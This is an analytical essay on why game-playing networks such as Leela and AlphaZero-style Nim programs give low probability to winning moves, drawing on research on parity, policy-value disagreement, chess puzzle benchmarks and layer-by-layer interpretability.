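Nim is much simpler than chess, and yet the policies that Zhou and Riis trained on it were far worse than Leela's. Each move takes counters from one heap, and the last counter wins. To find the winning moves, write each heap size in binary and count the ones in each column. Here are the columns for heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
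| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A player wins by making every column even. Only the twos column is odd here, so the winning move has to change that column and leave the others alone. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 does this. Changing the 4 to a 6 or the 5 to a 7 would also work, but players can't add counters, so only one of the 12 legal moves wins.

Any reply from the heaps of 1, 4 and 5 makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make all the columns even again and keep doing so until the board is empty. A player who has to move when every column is even loses against correct play.

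Parity is whether a count is odd or even, and seeing only part of a position gives no hint about the parity of the whole. Suppose the heap of 5 is hidden and could have any size from 0 to 7. With heaps of 3 and 4 in view, the player to move is lost only if the hidden heap is 7. For any other two visible heaps of up to 7, there is also exactly one hidden size that makes the position lost, so seeing two of the three heaps doesn't change the odds. In chess, by contrast, seeing half the board usually gives some hint about who is better. Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks struggle with Nim because they normally learn by picking up such partial hints.

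They trained an AlphaZero-style program on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest also had a heap of 13. They encoded the board as a row of ones for counters and zeros for removed counters, with a marker between heaps. They chose an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one item at a time and can in theory keep track of parity.

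| Heaps | Possible positions | Legal moves at the start | Simulations per move | Policy's top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | 50 | Clearly better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | 60 | Less of an advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | 100 | Almost the same as random |

Even on five heaps, the policy's top move was right only about 40% of the time, judging by a comparison Zhou and Riis make with a later experiment. It did much better at the start of the game, where it gave 97.9% to the only winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. The program sees that position in every training game. (Zhou and Riis call a program that wins from the start a champion, and one that plays every position correctly an expert.)

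The figures for the value estimate are harder to interpret because the player to move wins most of the positions. Zhou and Riis report that the estimate correctly identified the winner in 90% of five-heap positions, just over 60% of six-heap positions and about 50% of seven-heap positions, which they compare with random guessing. The player to move loses only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions, so a network that always predicted a win would also have been right 90% of the time. On seven heaps it would have been right about 94% of the time. The 90% is therefore no evidence by itself that the network had learned to evaluate Nim, although its estimates for individual moves at the start were good.

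### How the Nim searches failed

In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The learned policy gave 97.4% of its probability to taking 8 instead, and at most 0.2% to the winning move. The value estimate correctly rated taking 8 as almost certainly losing, but the search hadn't found the winning move after more than 4 million simulations.

Zhou and Riis blame the prior, but the visit shares suggest that the value estimate was also at fault. The winning move received 1.56% of the first 64 visits, which is one visit. It still had only one after 65,536 simulations and about nine after 4.2 million. If the first visit had returned a high value, the search would have visited the move again right away. The network must have rated the position after the winning move below the position after some losing move, and the low prior then kept the search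 from exploring the winning move deeply enough to find the error.

In one six-heap position, the search eventually settled on the winning move even though the policy favored losing ones. The heaps are 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, and the winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The policy's four most probable moves all lose, and together they have 77.6% of the probability. The network also wrongly rated one of them, taking 9 from the heap of 10, as a likely win. The winning move had three visits after 64 simulations and still only three after 1,024, but it had 53.7% of the visits after 65,536 and 99.1% after 4.2 million.

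The policy was nearly uniform on the seven-heap starting position. The three winning moves are to take 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. (The paper lists taking 7 from the heap of 9, which doesn't win by the rule.) A uniform policy gives these three moves about 6% in total. The value estimates were also close to zero for every move, so neither they nor the policy could guide the search. After 4.2 million simulations, the winning moves in the heaps of 11 and 13 had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% each would get from an even split.

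### Is parity the cause?

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on the five-heap board. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that store separate move probabilities and a value for each position, and kept everything else the same. Their move choices and value predictions were each correct in about 80% of positions, and their policy accuracy was about twice the network's. Self-play and search therefore produced good enough training targets on this board, but the network did not make full use of them.

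This doesn't show that parity in particular was the cause. A table learns each position separately, so it can average out errors in the targets, while an error in one position can change a network's output in many others. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network to guessing on parity problems of moderate size. Early self-play produces many wrong labels, so noise may be part of the cause. The table results also can't explain the seven-heap failure, because Zhou and Riis didn't check whether the search was producing useful targets in that case.

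In the second control, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. Parity no longer matters, and the best plan is always to take one counter and save the others for later turns. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. In one position, it gave 93% probability to the first player's three ways of taking one counter, and 83% to the second player's two ways when it was that player's turn.

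That comparison is weak because the new game is so easy. Taking one counter is a good move whatever the heap sizes, but in Nim the network has to work out each heap's size from a row of ones, convert it to binary and combine the results, and it could have failed at any of these steps. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't try many networks or settings, and that their network treats the order of the heaps as if it might matter, which it doesn't in Nim.

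A more convincing test would be to train the same network directly on the correct moves for every five-heap position. If it still failed, self-play couldn't be the cause, but if it succeeded, the most likely causes would be the wrong labels and uneven sample of positions in self-play. Zhou and Riis describe the problem as a limit on what networks can represent, but they chose an LSTM because it can represent parity in theory. The experiments are better evidence that this network didn't learn the rule than that it couldn't represent it.

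### A chess position that imitates Nim

Zhou and Riis also built a chess position to test whether Leela has similar trouble. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move there loses. On the left, the pawns allow a limited number of spare moves, so the players compete to make the last one. Zhou and Riis compare this to a version of Nim with heaps of 3 and 2 in which a player can take only one or two counters at a time. The comparison is loose, because that version of Nim has two winning moves and Zhou and Riis name only one in the chess position.

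White wins by moving the c-pawn to c4. These are Leela's estimates for its four favorite moves:

| Move | Prior | Winning chance from the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a4 | 50.4% | 18.4% |
| Pawn to c4 | 20.7% | 90.3% |
| Pawn to a3 | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Pawn to f7 | 4.4% | 6.0% |

Playing the policy's top move would lose, but the search found the winning move within three nodes because the policy gave it enough probability to be visited quickly and the value estimate was right. This is a near miss, unlike the mate in five that a Leela search had still not found after a million nodes.

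The position isn't strong evidence that parity is a special problem for Leela. Its value network evaluated the winning move correctly, which should be hard if the parity argument is right. The policy also made a similar mistake with the queen sacrifice on g8, which had a prior of 16% and doesn't involve parity.

The tablebases provide a better check, because the result of an ending with only kings and pawns often depends on whose turn it is. In king and pawn against king, the strong Leela policy made five mistakes in 8,596 positions. Its error rate was highest in pawn against pawn, where it was still right more than 99.5% of the time. Leela evidently learned to handle most of these cases, either through a general rule or by memorizing many examples.

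### When the policy and the value estimate disagree

In the Nim-like chess position, Leela's policy and value outputs favored different moves. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied such disagreements in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero trains the two outputs on separate targets and does not require them to agree.

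Their program trained on 500,000 games with 25 simulations per move. With search, it soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, which is the best possible result. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, reports that the program played considerably worse in the same games without search. He concludes that the policy isn't optimal and that search hides its weaknesses.

However, the program without search sampled its moves from the policy. If a policy gives 95% probability to sound moves at each of four turns, and always ranks one of them first, sampling from it will produce at least one unsound move in about 19% of games. The result shows that the policy leaves too much probability on bad moves for sampled play to be safe, but not how often it ranks a bad move first. Always playing the top-ranked move might have done much better.

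Some value estimates predicted a near-certain loss where the player to move could force a win, even when the policy gave most of its probability to the winning move. Judging from Grupen and colleagues' figures, the value error was close to the maximum in about 4% of all positions. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training.

To measure the disagreement, they built a second policy from the value estimates. It gives each move a probability by applying the softmax, at temperature 1, to the estimated values of the resulting positions. The misalignment score is the KL divergence

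$$D_{KL}(\pi_p \parallel \pi_v)$$

where π_v is this value-based policy and π_p is the usual one, which their definition takes from the search's visit counts.

The score can be high even when nothing is wrong. Suppose one of five moves wins, the other four lose, and both outputs are perfect. The usual policy gives the winning move 100%. But values only range from −1 to 1, so the softmax gives that move 65%, and the score is 0.43 instead of 0. Ties can raise the score further. If four moves all draw and the usual policy gives one of them 100%, the score is 1.39, although the outputs don't contradict each other.

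This makes the published scores hard to interpret. Grupen and colleagues looked for badly evaluated endgames in larger games by making the program play its least-favored moves. They found 10,241 such positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, with an average misalignment score of 1.41, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 0.975. Given the examples they show, some of the misalignment in these scores must be real disagreement, but some may only reflect a policy that concentrates on one of several good moves. A result in ordinary tic-tac-toe fits the second explanation: a version of the program that started its training games from random positions had much better value estimates than the standard one, but a higher misalignment score.

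They then changed the training in two ways. The program sometimes chose its moves from the value-based policy, and for each position it also trained on the rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. On the difficult positions, these changes reduced the misalignment score by 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 56.5% in Connect Four, and the average squared value error by 55% and 45%, respectively. They had selected those positions because the standard program made errors on them, which gave any other program an advantage. But they selected only positions where three separately trained copies of the standard program failed, so luck is a less likely explanation. The value errors also fell across all the positions of ordinary tic-tac-toe.

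### How far these results carry over

A learned policy can play ordinary chess well, unlike seven-heap Nim. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a program playing Leela's policy without any search has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs, and a nearly uniform policy could never reach it. A policy can fail completely when the winning moves depend on an exact calculation over the whole board, as in Nim. In chess and Go, such calculations probably matter in some local fights and endgames, but good play is usually possible without them.

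The small programs also had far fewer resources than Leela. Zhou and Riis's network had a single shared layer of 128 units and used 50 to 100 simulations per move, and the tic-tac-toe program used 25 simulations. Their error rates therefore can't be applied to Leela. But both programs played well from familiar positions and made serious mistakes elsewhere, so good results for Leela in familiar positions don't guarantee good play in others.

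The tablebase results are closer to ordinary play because they use the real rules and the real network. But they give equal weight to every legal position, including ones that almost never occur in a game. Their error rates could be too high for ordinary endgames if most mistakes occur in these rare positions, or too low if players tend to reach the difficult ones. *Assessing Human Error* combines tablebases with millions of recorded games, and the same method would measure how much probability a policy gives to the winning moves in endgames that people reach.

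Middlegames still cannot be tested exactly. They have far more pieces and legal moves, and the consequences of a move can take much longer to appear, so a policy that is right 99.8% of the time with four pieces could be much less reliable there. But it has also trained on far more middlegames than odd four-piece endings. If mistakes are most common in positions that rarely occur in training, as the tic-tac-toe results suggest, the number of pieces may matter less than how unusual the position is.

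## Tests on chess puzzles

Chess puzzles are the closest thing to a set of known correct answers for the middlegame. Each puzzle is a position, usually from a real game, where a deep engine search has found one clearly best move, often the first of several in a sequence. Researchers can run a policy on hundreds of thousands of these positions and measure how much probability it gives to each correct move. However, puzzles are not typical chess positions, and the way Lichess selects them affects what the results mean.

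### How Lichess makes and rates its puzzles

Lichess offered 6,057,356 puzzles for download in July 2026. To find them, it went through 600 million analyzed games and had Stockfish search the interesting positions again, with 40 million nodes for each. That is about 16 times the effort spent on each position in the previous set, according to Lichess' announcement, *New Puzzles are here!* The work took more than 100 years of processor time. Users had complained about the older puzzles, so Lichess made sure each new one had a single clear solution.

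Every move the solver has to find must be an "only move", meaning that any other move would make the solver's position considerably worse. The one exception is a mate in one, where any checkmate counts. This rule makes puzzles convenient for measuring coverage because most positions have only one strong move, so a policy's probability for that move is also its total probability on strong moves.

Lichess's description of the file includes an example of such a puzzle. White has just moved a rook, uncovering a bishop's attack on Black's queen. Black checks with a rook, then takes the bishop with it, and White recaptures with a rook. Black's queen then gives check while attacking that rook, and Black wins it on the next move. Black has to find four moves, the second of which gives up a rook for a bishop. The puzzle has the tags "sacrifice" and "fork" and a rating of 2671.

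That rating comes from people's attempts at the puzzle. Lichess treats each attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, so the puzzle gains points when someone fails it. It uses Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The uncertainty can be large (the 95% range for the example above is about 200 points either way), so a set of puzzles rated 2400 or more will include some whose true rating is lower.

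The only-move rule favors forcing moves, such as checks, captures and direct threats. After a forcing move, the opponent has few sensible replies, and the solver often has just one good way to continue. A quiet improvement, such as moving a knight to a better square, fails the rule because it can usually be played a move later or has alternatives that are nearly as good. The rule also favors sacrifices, because when a sacrifice wins by force, ordinary moves usually leave the game roughly as it was, and that difference is large enough to make a puzzle. If an ordinary move also wins, the position has two solutions and Lichess leaves it out.

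*Open sourced positional puzzles*, a post by a Lichess user, offers 2,200 positions whose best moves are positional rather than tactical. The user collected them with three very strong players because puzzles with quiet solutions are scarce.

This selection could bias a test of a policy in either direction. Sacrifices look bad at first glance, so a policy may underrate them more than other moves, and a puzzle set would then exaggerate how often strong moves get a low probability. But forcing lines follow patterns that a network can learn from many examples. A quiet move that is the only way to hold a difficult position may be harder for a policy to recognize, and puzzle sets contain few of those. People also have an advantage over the network because they know that a puzzle has a solution, while the network receives the position exactly as it would in a game.

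### What the Leela network solved

Miłosz and colleagues tested a released Leela network before they retrained it. The network is a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 15 layers and about 191 million weights, and it receives the current position and the seven before it. They had it play its top move without search and also computed its solution probability.

| Test | Puzzles | Solved with the top move | Solution probability (geometric mean) |
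|---|---|---|---|
| General set | 100,000 | 93.85% | 66.0% |
| Rated 2400 or more | 20,000 | 60.01% | 19.9% |
| Mate in 1 | 20,000 | 99.94% | 91.5% |
| Mate in 2 | 20,000 | 98.82% | 81.9% |
| Mate in 3 | 20,000 | 92.58% | 61.5% |
| Mate in 4 | 20,000 | 77.16% | 34.4% |
| Mate in 5 | 4,465 | 58.01% | 16.1% |

The last two columns differ because solution probability can be low even when every top move is right. Sampled play would solve 30.2% of the hard puzzles on average, which is the arithmetic mean of their solution probabilities. Top-move play solves about twice as many.

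Even on mates in one, the easiest test, the policy gives some probability to moves that don't mate. It ranks a mating move first in all but about 12 of the 20,000 puzzles, but the mean probability of mating at once is only 91.5%. The training target is probably the cause. The policy learned to predict a search's visits to each move, and a search that has found several ways to win gains little by concentrating its visits on the fastest.

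The solution probability has to fall as mates get longer because it is the product of more move probabilities, but the individual moves also get less probability. Taking the fifth root of 16.1% gives a geometric mean of 69% per move for mates in five, compared with 91.5% for mates in one. Most of the drop seems to come at the start of the line. After a correct first move and a reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If these shorter mates are about as difficult as those in the mate-in-four test, dividing 16.1% by 34.4% gives an estimated mean probability of 47% for the first move. The same calculation gives 56% for mates in four, 75% for mates in three and 90% for mates in two.

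The policy is much less certain when the mate is further away, but on average it still gives the right first move a lot of probability. Its 58% accuracy for mates in five does not mean that it gives the right move almost no probability in the other 42%.

Puzzles that are hard for people are also hard for the network. The ones it solved had an average rating of 1,429, and the ones it failed averaged 2,190. The network could have found different puzzles hard, because it learned from its own program's games and has no information about which moves people overlook.

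### How far down the missed solutions were

The 100,000 general puzzles contain 231,739 positions in which the solver has to move. The policy's top move was wrong in 6,840 of them (2.95%). These errors occurred in 6,150 puzzles, so at least 89% of the failed puzzles contained only one wrong move.

Miłosz and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by the probability the policy gave to the solution.

| Probability of the solution | Positions | Share of wrong answers | Share of all positions |
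|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 2,208 | 32.3% | 0.95% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 42.4% | 1.25% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | 19.7% | 0.58% |
| Less than 5% | 390 | 5.7% | 0.17% |

The solution ranked second in 71% of the wrong answers and had a probability of at least 15% in about three-quarters of them. It ranked sixth or lower in only 186 positions, which is 2.7% of the wrong answers and 0.08% of all positions.

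In one position in 594, the policy's top move was wrong and the solution had less than 5% probability. This count includes almost every position in the sample where the solution had less than 5%. When the top move is right, the solution is the most probable move, and it can have less than 5% only if the policy spreads its probability almost evenly over more than 20 moves.

Rank and probability identify different sets of failures. A move ranked sixth can have a probability of up to 16.7%, if the five above it have the same. Since only 186 solutions ranked sixth or lower, at least 204 of the 390 solutions with less than 5% must have ranked between second and fifth. A test of top-five accuracy would count all of those as successes, even though the policy had put nearly all its probability on a few wrong moves, often perhaps on just one.

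For a program that searches, the other 94% of the wrong answers are a minor problem. With the settings used earlier for the search formula, a search tries a move with a prior of 5% after about 26 simulations. It then usually recognizes the move as good, as Sandmann and colleagues found when they reran Leela's training search on failed puzzles. The near misses are also the easiest failures to fix with further training.

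A program that always plays its policy's top move gets no such help and misses the solution in all 6,840 positions.

Strong moves with a probability close to zero are rare in this sample, but the results don't show exactly how rare, because the lowest group covers everything from 5% down to zero. Up to 390 solutions could be below 1%, or even below 0.1%. The difference matters because a search would easily find a solution with a probability of 4%, but could need hundreds of thousands of simulations to find one with 0.01%.

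Some of the 390 positions may not be policy errors, because counts of very rare events are sensitive to wrong labels. If one recorded answer in 2,000 were wrong or had an equally good alternative, that would affect about 116 positions. If the policy rightly gave most of those answers a very low probability, they would make up a large part of the lowest group. Searching all 390 positions again with a much longer time limit would settle this and take fairly little compute.

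The rate is probably higher in difficult positions. The network fails 40% of the puzzles rated 2400 or more. In the general set, 390 of every 6,150 failed puzzles contain a solution to which the network gives a probability below 5%. If the same proportion holds for failures among the hard puzzles, about one hard puzzle in 40 would contain such a solution. The real figure could well be higher, because the network gives much lower probabilities to the solutions of hard puzzles.

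### Networks trained on engine values

Tests of this kind draw heavily on the work of Ruoss and colleagues, who released 10,000 Lichess puzzles with their 2024 networks. Leela's unmodified policy solves 93.52% of these puzzles, about the same as its score on the larger set.

Their main network predicts Stockfish's win percentage for one move at a time, so it has to evaluate every legal move to find the one with the highest prediction, whereas Leela's policy needs only a single evaluation.

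In 2024, the extra work seemed to help. The network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2299 against other programs, while AlphaZero's policy without search had only 1777. Single-evaluation policies have improved greatly since then. Miłosz and colleagues cite a rating of about 2374 for the Leela network they tested. That rating comes from a different tournament, so its 75-point lead over the network of Ruoss and colleagues means little, but the old gap of more than 500 points seems to have closed. The Leela network differs from AlphaZero's in size, design and training, and these ratings don't show which of these differences mattered.

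Ratings of this sort depend heavily on the opponents. The network rated 2299 against programs was rated 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling any of these networks a grandmaster, partly because none has played at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

Choosing moves by value can still correct some of a policy's mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues show six positions in which Leela's policy ranked a wrong move first. In five of them, its value estimate was 17 to 50 percentage points higher after the winning move than after the policy's top move. In one, a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. White's estimated expected score was 100% after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives, but the policy ranked the sacrifice third. In another, the solution gives up both rooks for the queen. The policy ranked it fifth, with a probability of 10%,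 although the value estimate was 94% after it and 61% after the policy's top move.

Neither puzzle is hard for people, with ratings of 1326 and 1096. A program that looked one move ahead and compared the values would have rejected the policy's choice in both. The six positions don't show how often this happens, though, because Miłosz and colleagues picked them from puzzles that one of their retrained policies had learned to solve. Sandmann and colleagues found a related problem inside a smaller Leela network, whose middle layers often favored a winning move that the final layers then dropped.

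### A mate in five that a million nodes missed

In a few positions, a long search failed as well. Zhou and Riis describe one from a game between Leela and Stockfish, in which White can force checkmate in five moves by starting with a rook move to c2. An older Leela network gave these estimates for its four favorite moves, which the table names by destination square:

| Move to | Prior | Winning chance from the value estimate |
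|---|---|---|
| a5 (a rook check) | 35.9% | 64.5% |
| c2 (forces mate) | 16.5% | 63.5% |
| e2 | 10.3% | 49.8% |
| b3 | 4.7% | 53.0% |

The search still hadn't found the mate after more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis blame the policy, which they describe as "blind" to crucial moves. But by the standard of the puzzle tests, this is a near miss, because the right move ranks second, has a substantial probability, and has a value estimate almost as high as that of the top-ranked move.

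A prior of 16.5% is high enough that the search must have tried the move early. With a search constant of 1.5, it would do so within about ten simulations. If both rook moves then kept their first value estimates, the move to c2 would get about 12,000 of the first million visits. The real number could be quite different, because these estimates change as the search goes deeper.

The value estimate is a more likely cause. White has a forced win after the move to c2, so the correct winning chance is 100%, but the network estimated 63.5%. With a correct estimate, the search would have switched to the move on its first visit. Instead, it had to find White's next four moves leading to mate, including a reply to each of Black's defenses.

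Low priors on those later moves could easily have prevented this. If White's second and third moves each had a prior of 1%, like the two quiet moves in the earlier example, the second move would get only about 16 visits even if all 12,000 reached the position before it. That is far too few for the search to try the third move.

This explanation is possible but unconfirmed, since Zhou and Riis give no priors or values for the later positions. It also requires the value estimate to have failed a second time. If the network had evaluated the position after the second move as winning for White, a single visit there would have been enough to make the search return to it.

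Zhou and Riis point out that a conventional engine would usually find such a mate almost at once. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which tries moves to a given depth and skips those that provably or probably won't affect the result. A mate in five is only nine moves deep, counting both players' moves, so the search can reach it without a network that gives each of White's moves a high probability.

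Zhou and Riis call the rook check a blunder, but they don't give the exact result after it, so its effect on the game is less clear. If White still wins, but more slowly, the program missed the mate but not necessarily the win, and the check is also a strong move in the sense that it keeps the best achievable result.

### Plaskett's Puzzle

The other failure is on a chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. It became famous after the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) gave Leela a corrected version, in which White mates in 15 moves, and let it search 60 million nodes. Leela didn't find the mate in any of five trials.

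The winning first move is a knight check on f6. The table gives Leela's averages for that move and five others.

| First move | Prior | Share of visits | Winning chance after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes on e3 | 15.75% | 92.35% | 3.01% |
| Pawn to d8, becoming a queen | 13.33% | 1.27% | 5.02% |
| Bishop to c2 | 9.22% | 1.07% | 4.20% |
| Knight to f6 (forces mate) | 7.40% | 0.36% | 4.86% |
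| King to c6 | 7.23% | 2.39% | 5.44% |
| Pawn to d8, becoming a rook | 3.11% | 0.53% | 5.86% |

Leela's search had visited the right move about 216,000 times, so it had not overlooked the move, but it needed far more visits to find the mate. When Maharaj and colleagues played that first move on the board and let Leela search from there, it found the mate after about 5.5 million nodes, roughly 25 times as many.

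The prior accounts for only a small part of this shortfall. If the search had divided its 60 million nodes in proportion to the priors, the knight check would have received 4.4 million, not far from the number it needed. It actually received about a twentieth of that.

Most of the visits went to a capture that had the lowest winning chance of the six moves. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this to another of the network's outputs, which predicts how much longer the game will last. When every move seems to lose, Leela's search favors the one that delays defeat, and the capture had the longest predicted game. This happened here because the value estimate wrongly rated a winning position as lost.

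Leela's best line after the knight check begins with the correct first two moves, but on the third it promotes a pawn to a knight and ends up in a lost position. The correct third move is a bishop check on c2 that lets Black's king take a knight. In the composer's main line, White then promotes a pawn to a queen and loses it too. With a bishop as the only piece left besides the king, White makes a series of quiet bishop moves until Black can no longer stop the mate.

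Almost any evaluation based on ordinary games would rate White as losing during most of that line. As Maharaj and colleagues explain, the sacrifice looks worthwhile only once the search has found the whole mate, so each visit along the way is more likely to lower the move's average evaluation than to raise it. They don't report the policy's probabilities for the bishop check or the quiet moves after it. Very low priors for those moves may have slowed the search further, but they can't have ruled the moves out completely, since Leela found the mate once it had the first move.

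We can use a breakdown of the node count to estimate how long Leela would have needed from the original position. If the knight check kept a constant 0.36% share, it would reach 5.5 million visits after about 1.5 billion nodes. If its visits grew only with the square root of the total, as the search formula predicts for a move that keeps looking worse, it would take about 39 billion nodes.

Stockfish solved the puzzle after searching nearly 1.9 billion nodes. Starting after the first move, it needed about 500 million, around 90 times as many as Leela. Leela's network therefore guided the search very efficiently through the rest of the solution, although it had failed to find the first move. Measured by computing time, the comparison favors Stockfish, which examines positions about a thousand times faster on tournament hardware. Based on that difference in speed, Maharaj and colleagues estimate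 that they had given Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

Zhou and Riis are not surprised that Leela struggles with composed problems, because it trained to win games from the normal starting position. Both failures also involve older networks, and a current one may evaluate these positions correctly. Anyone with the program could check this by recording the prior and the value estimate before each move of the solution.

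The puzzle tests can't measure how common such failures are. Lichess's method gives Stockfish 40 million nodes per position, about 2% of what Stockfish needed for Plaskett's Puzzle. If a position from a real game had an equally deep solution, Lichess would probably miss it, and it would not be among the 231,739 positions in which very low probabilities were so rare.

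## What happens inside the network when it drops a strong move

The puzzle tests show how often a policy ranks a strong move too low, but not where in the network this happens. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this in a Leela network with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. In many puzzles that the network failed, the top move they read from an earlier layer was the winning one, but a later layer ranked another move above it.

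### Reading a policy from each layer

Leela's network represents each of the 64 squares as a list of 768 numbers. Every layer adds corrections to these lists in two steps. An attention step carries information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. After the last layer, an output stage called the policy head computes each move's score from the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

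To read a policy from layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set the corrections of all later layers to zero and run the policy head on what remains. This technique, the logit lens, comes from research on language models. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it because Leela rescales its lists after every correction, and the policy head takes rescaled numbers as input. They keep the later rescaling steps and remove only the corrections, along with some constants that the rescaling steps add. Keeping those constants would have changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

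The method assumes that the numbers in a middle layer mean roughly the same thing as those in the final layer. Training fitted the policy head only to the final layer's numbers, so the head could misread those from a middle layer.

The best evidence for the assumption is that the policies get stronger with depth. When each policy played its top move, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network, which ends at layer 14 (counting from 0). Random misreadings wouldn't produce such a steady rise. But the middle layers' policies still play weakly, and their move rankings bear little resemblance to the final ranking until about layer 12.

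In one of the paper's examples, Black can force mate in two by giving up the queen on b1. The output gives a slightly higher probability to a pawn move to b5, which loses.

| Policy read from | Queen takes on b1 | Pawn to b5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 62.9% | 0.3% |
| Layer 4 | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| Layer 8 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| Layer 12 | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| Layer 13 | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| Output | 36.0% | 36.1% |

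Early layers tend to favor captures of any kind, including this correct one, so the 62.9% at layer 0 doesn't show that the network has found the mate. At layer 13 the sacrifice has 57.0%, but the last layer alone lowers it by 21 percentage points and raises the pawn move by 27. Always playing the top move would lose this game, while sampling from the final probabilities would find the mate 36% of the time.

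### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. To collect them, they started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the difficult ones, in which a weaker network gave the first move less than 5%. They also required a forcing line, in which the weaker network gave the opponent's reply more than 70%. The correct first move had to be the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. The full network also had to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% when it was given the position just before that move. This left 8,648 positions. With similar filters, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved.

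The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network's top move is quiet in 68.3%. Both figures partly reflect how the set was built. The filters select for sacrifices because a weak network tends to miss them, and a wrong answer will usually be quiet because most legal moves in a typical position are. The 10,000 unfiltered puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues released allow a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

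Ranking first at an earlier layer is also a loose criterion, because with so many layers, a capture or check could rank first in one of them by luck. The correct move was still the top choice at layer 13 in only 44% of the forgotten puzzles. The last layer's attention step raised this to 63.4%, and the feed-forward step after it lowered it to zero, so in most of these puzzles the final step puts the wrong move first.

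The dropped solutions usually keep a fair amount of probability. The median is 15.9%, down from 26.2% at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues also used Stockfish to sort all the legal moves by their results, which shows where the rest of the probability went:

| Moves | Average total probability |
|---|---|
| The solution | 16.9% |
| Other winning moves | 0.7% |
| Slightly better for the solver | 8.4% |
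| About equal | 28.3% |
| Slightly worse for the solver | 18.7% |
| Losing | 27.0% |

A move sampled from the policy would win about 18% of the time and lose 27% of the time. 18% is low, but it is far above the 0.1% or 0.01% at which a search of ordinary length would miss a move.

The network's value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the policy's top move in 97.0% of these positions. But this comparison uses the positions after each move, and playing the correct move removes much of the difficulty. In the puzzle position itself, the value estimate makes the same mistake as the policy. It gives the solver on average a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing, and the winning chance rises to 75.6% only after the correct move.

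### Testing for look-ahead

A network without search could still calculate a few moves ahead inside its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the same Leela network solves. In a typical line, the solver moves, the opponent replies, and the solver moves again. Researchers in this area count each side's move separately, so they call the solver's second move the third move of the line.

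The first test changes the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn that spoils the solution, and runs the network on both versions. It then copies the numbers for one square from the changed board into the run on the original board. If the probability of the correct move drops, the network was using the information stored on that square. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other moves) by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

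The second test showed that an attention unit in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the third test, a small trained decoder, called a probe, correctly predicted the third move from the network's internal numbers 92% of the time.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves and found a weak but measurable signal for the seventh. It also found that the network processes more than one line, since disrupting the squares of one winning line often made it choose another. The mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The attention unit in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as after a typical sacrifice. In some other types, disrupting any single attention unit made little difference.

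Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three original tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the third move mattered more than other squares. In one mate in two, cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered the solution's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

These results show that information about the winning line is present and still supports the correct move, but not that it put the move on top in the earlier layers. A further test examined this in 2,068 puzzles where the first test had detected look-ahead and the correct move was on top at layer 13. Cutting the link removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the most active other link in the same unit did so in 5.8%. Also cutting the corresponding link in a second unit raised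 the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the control.

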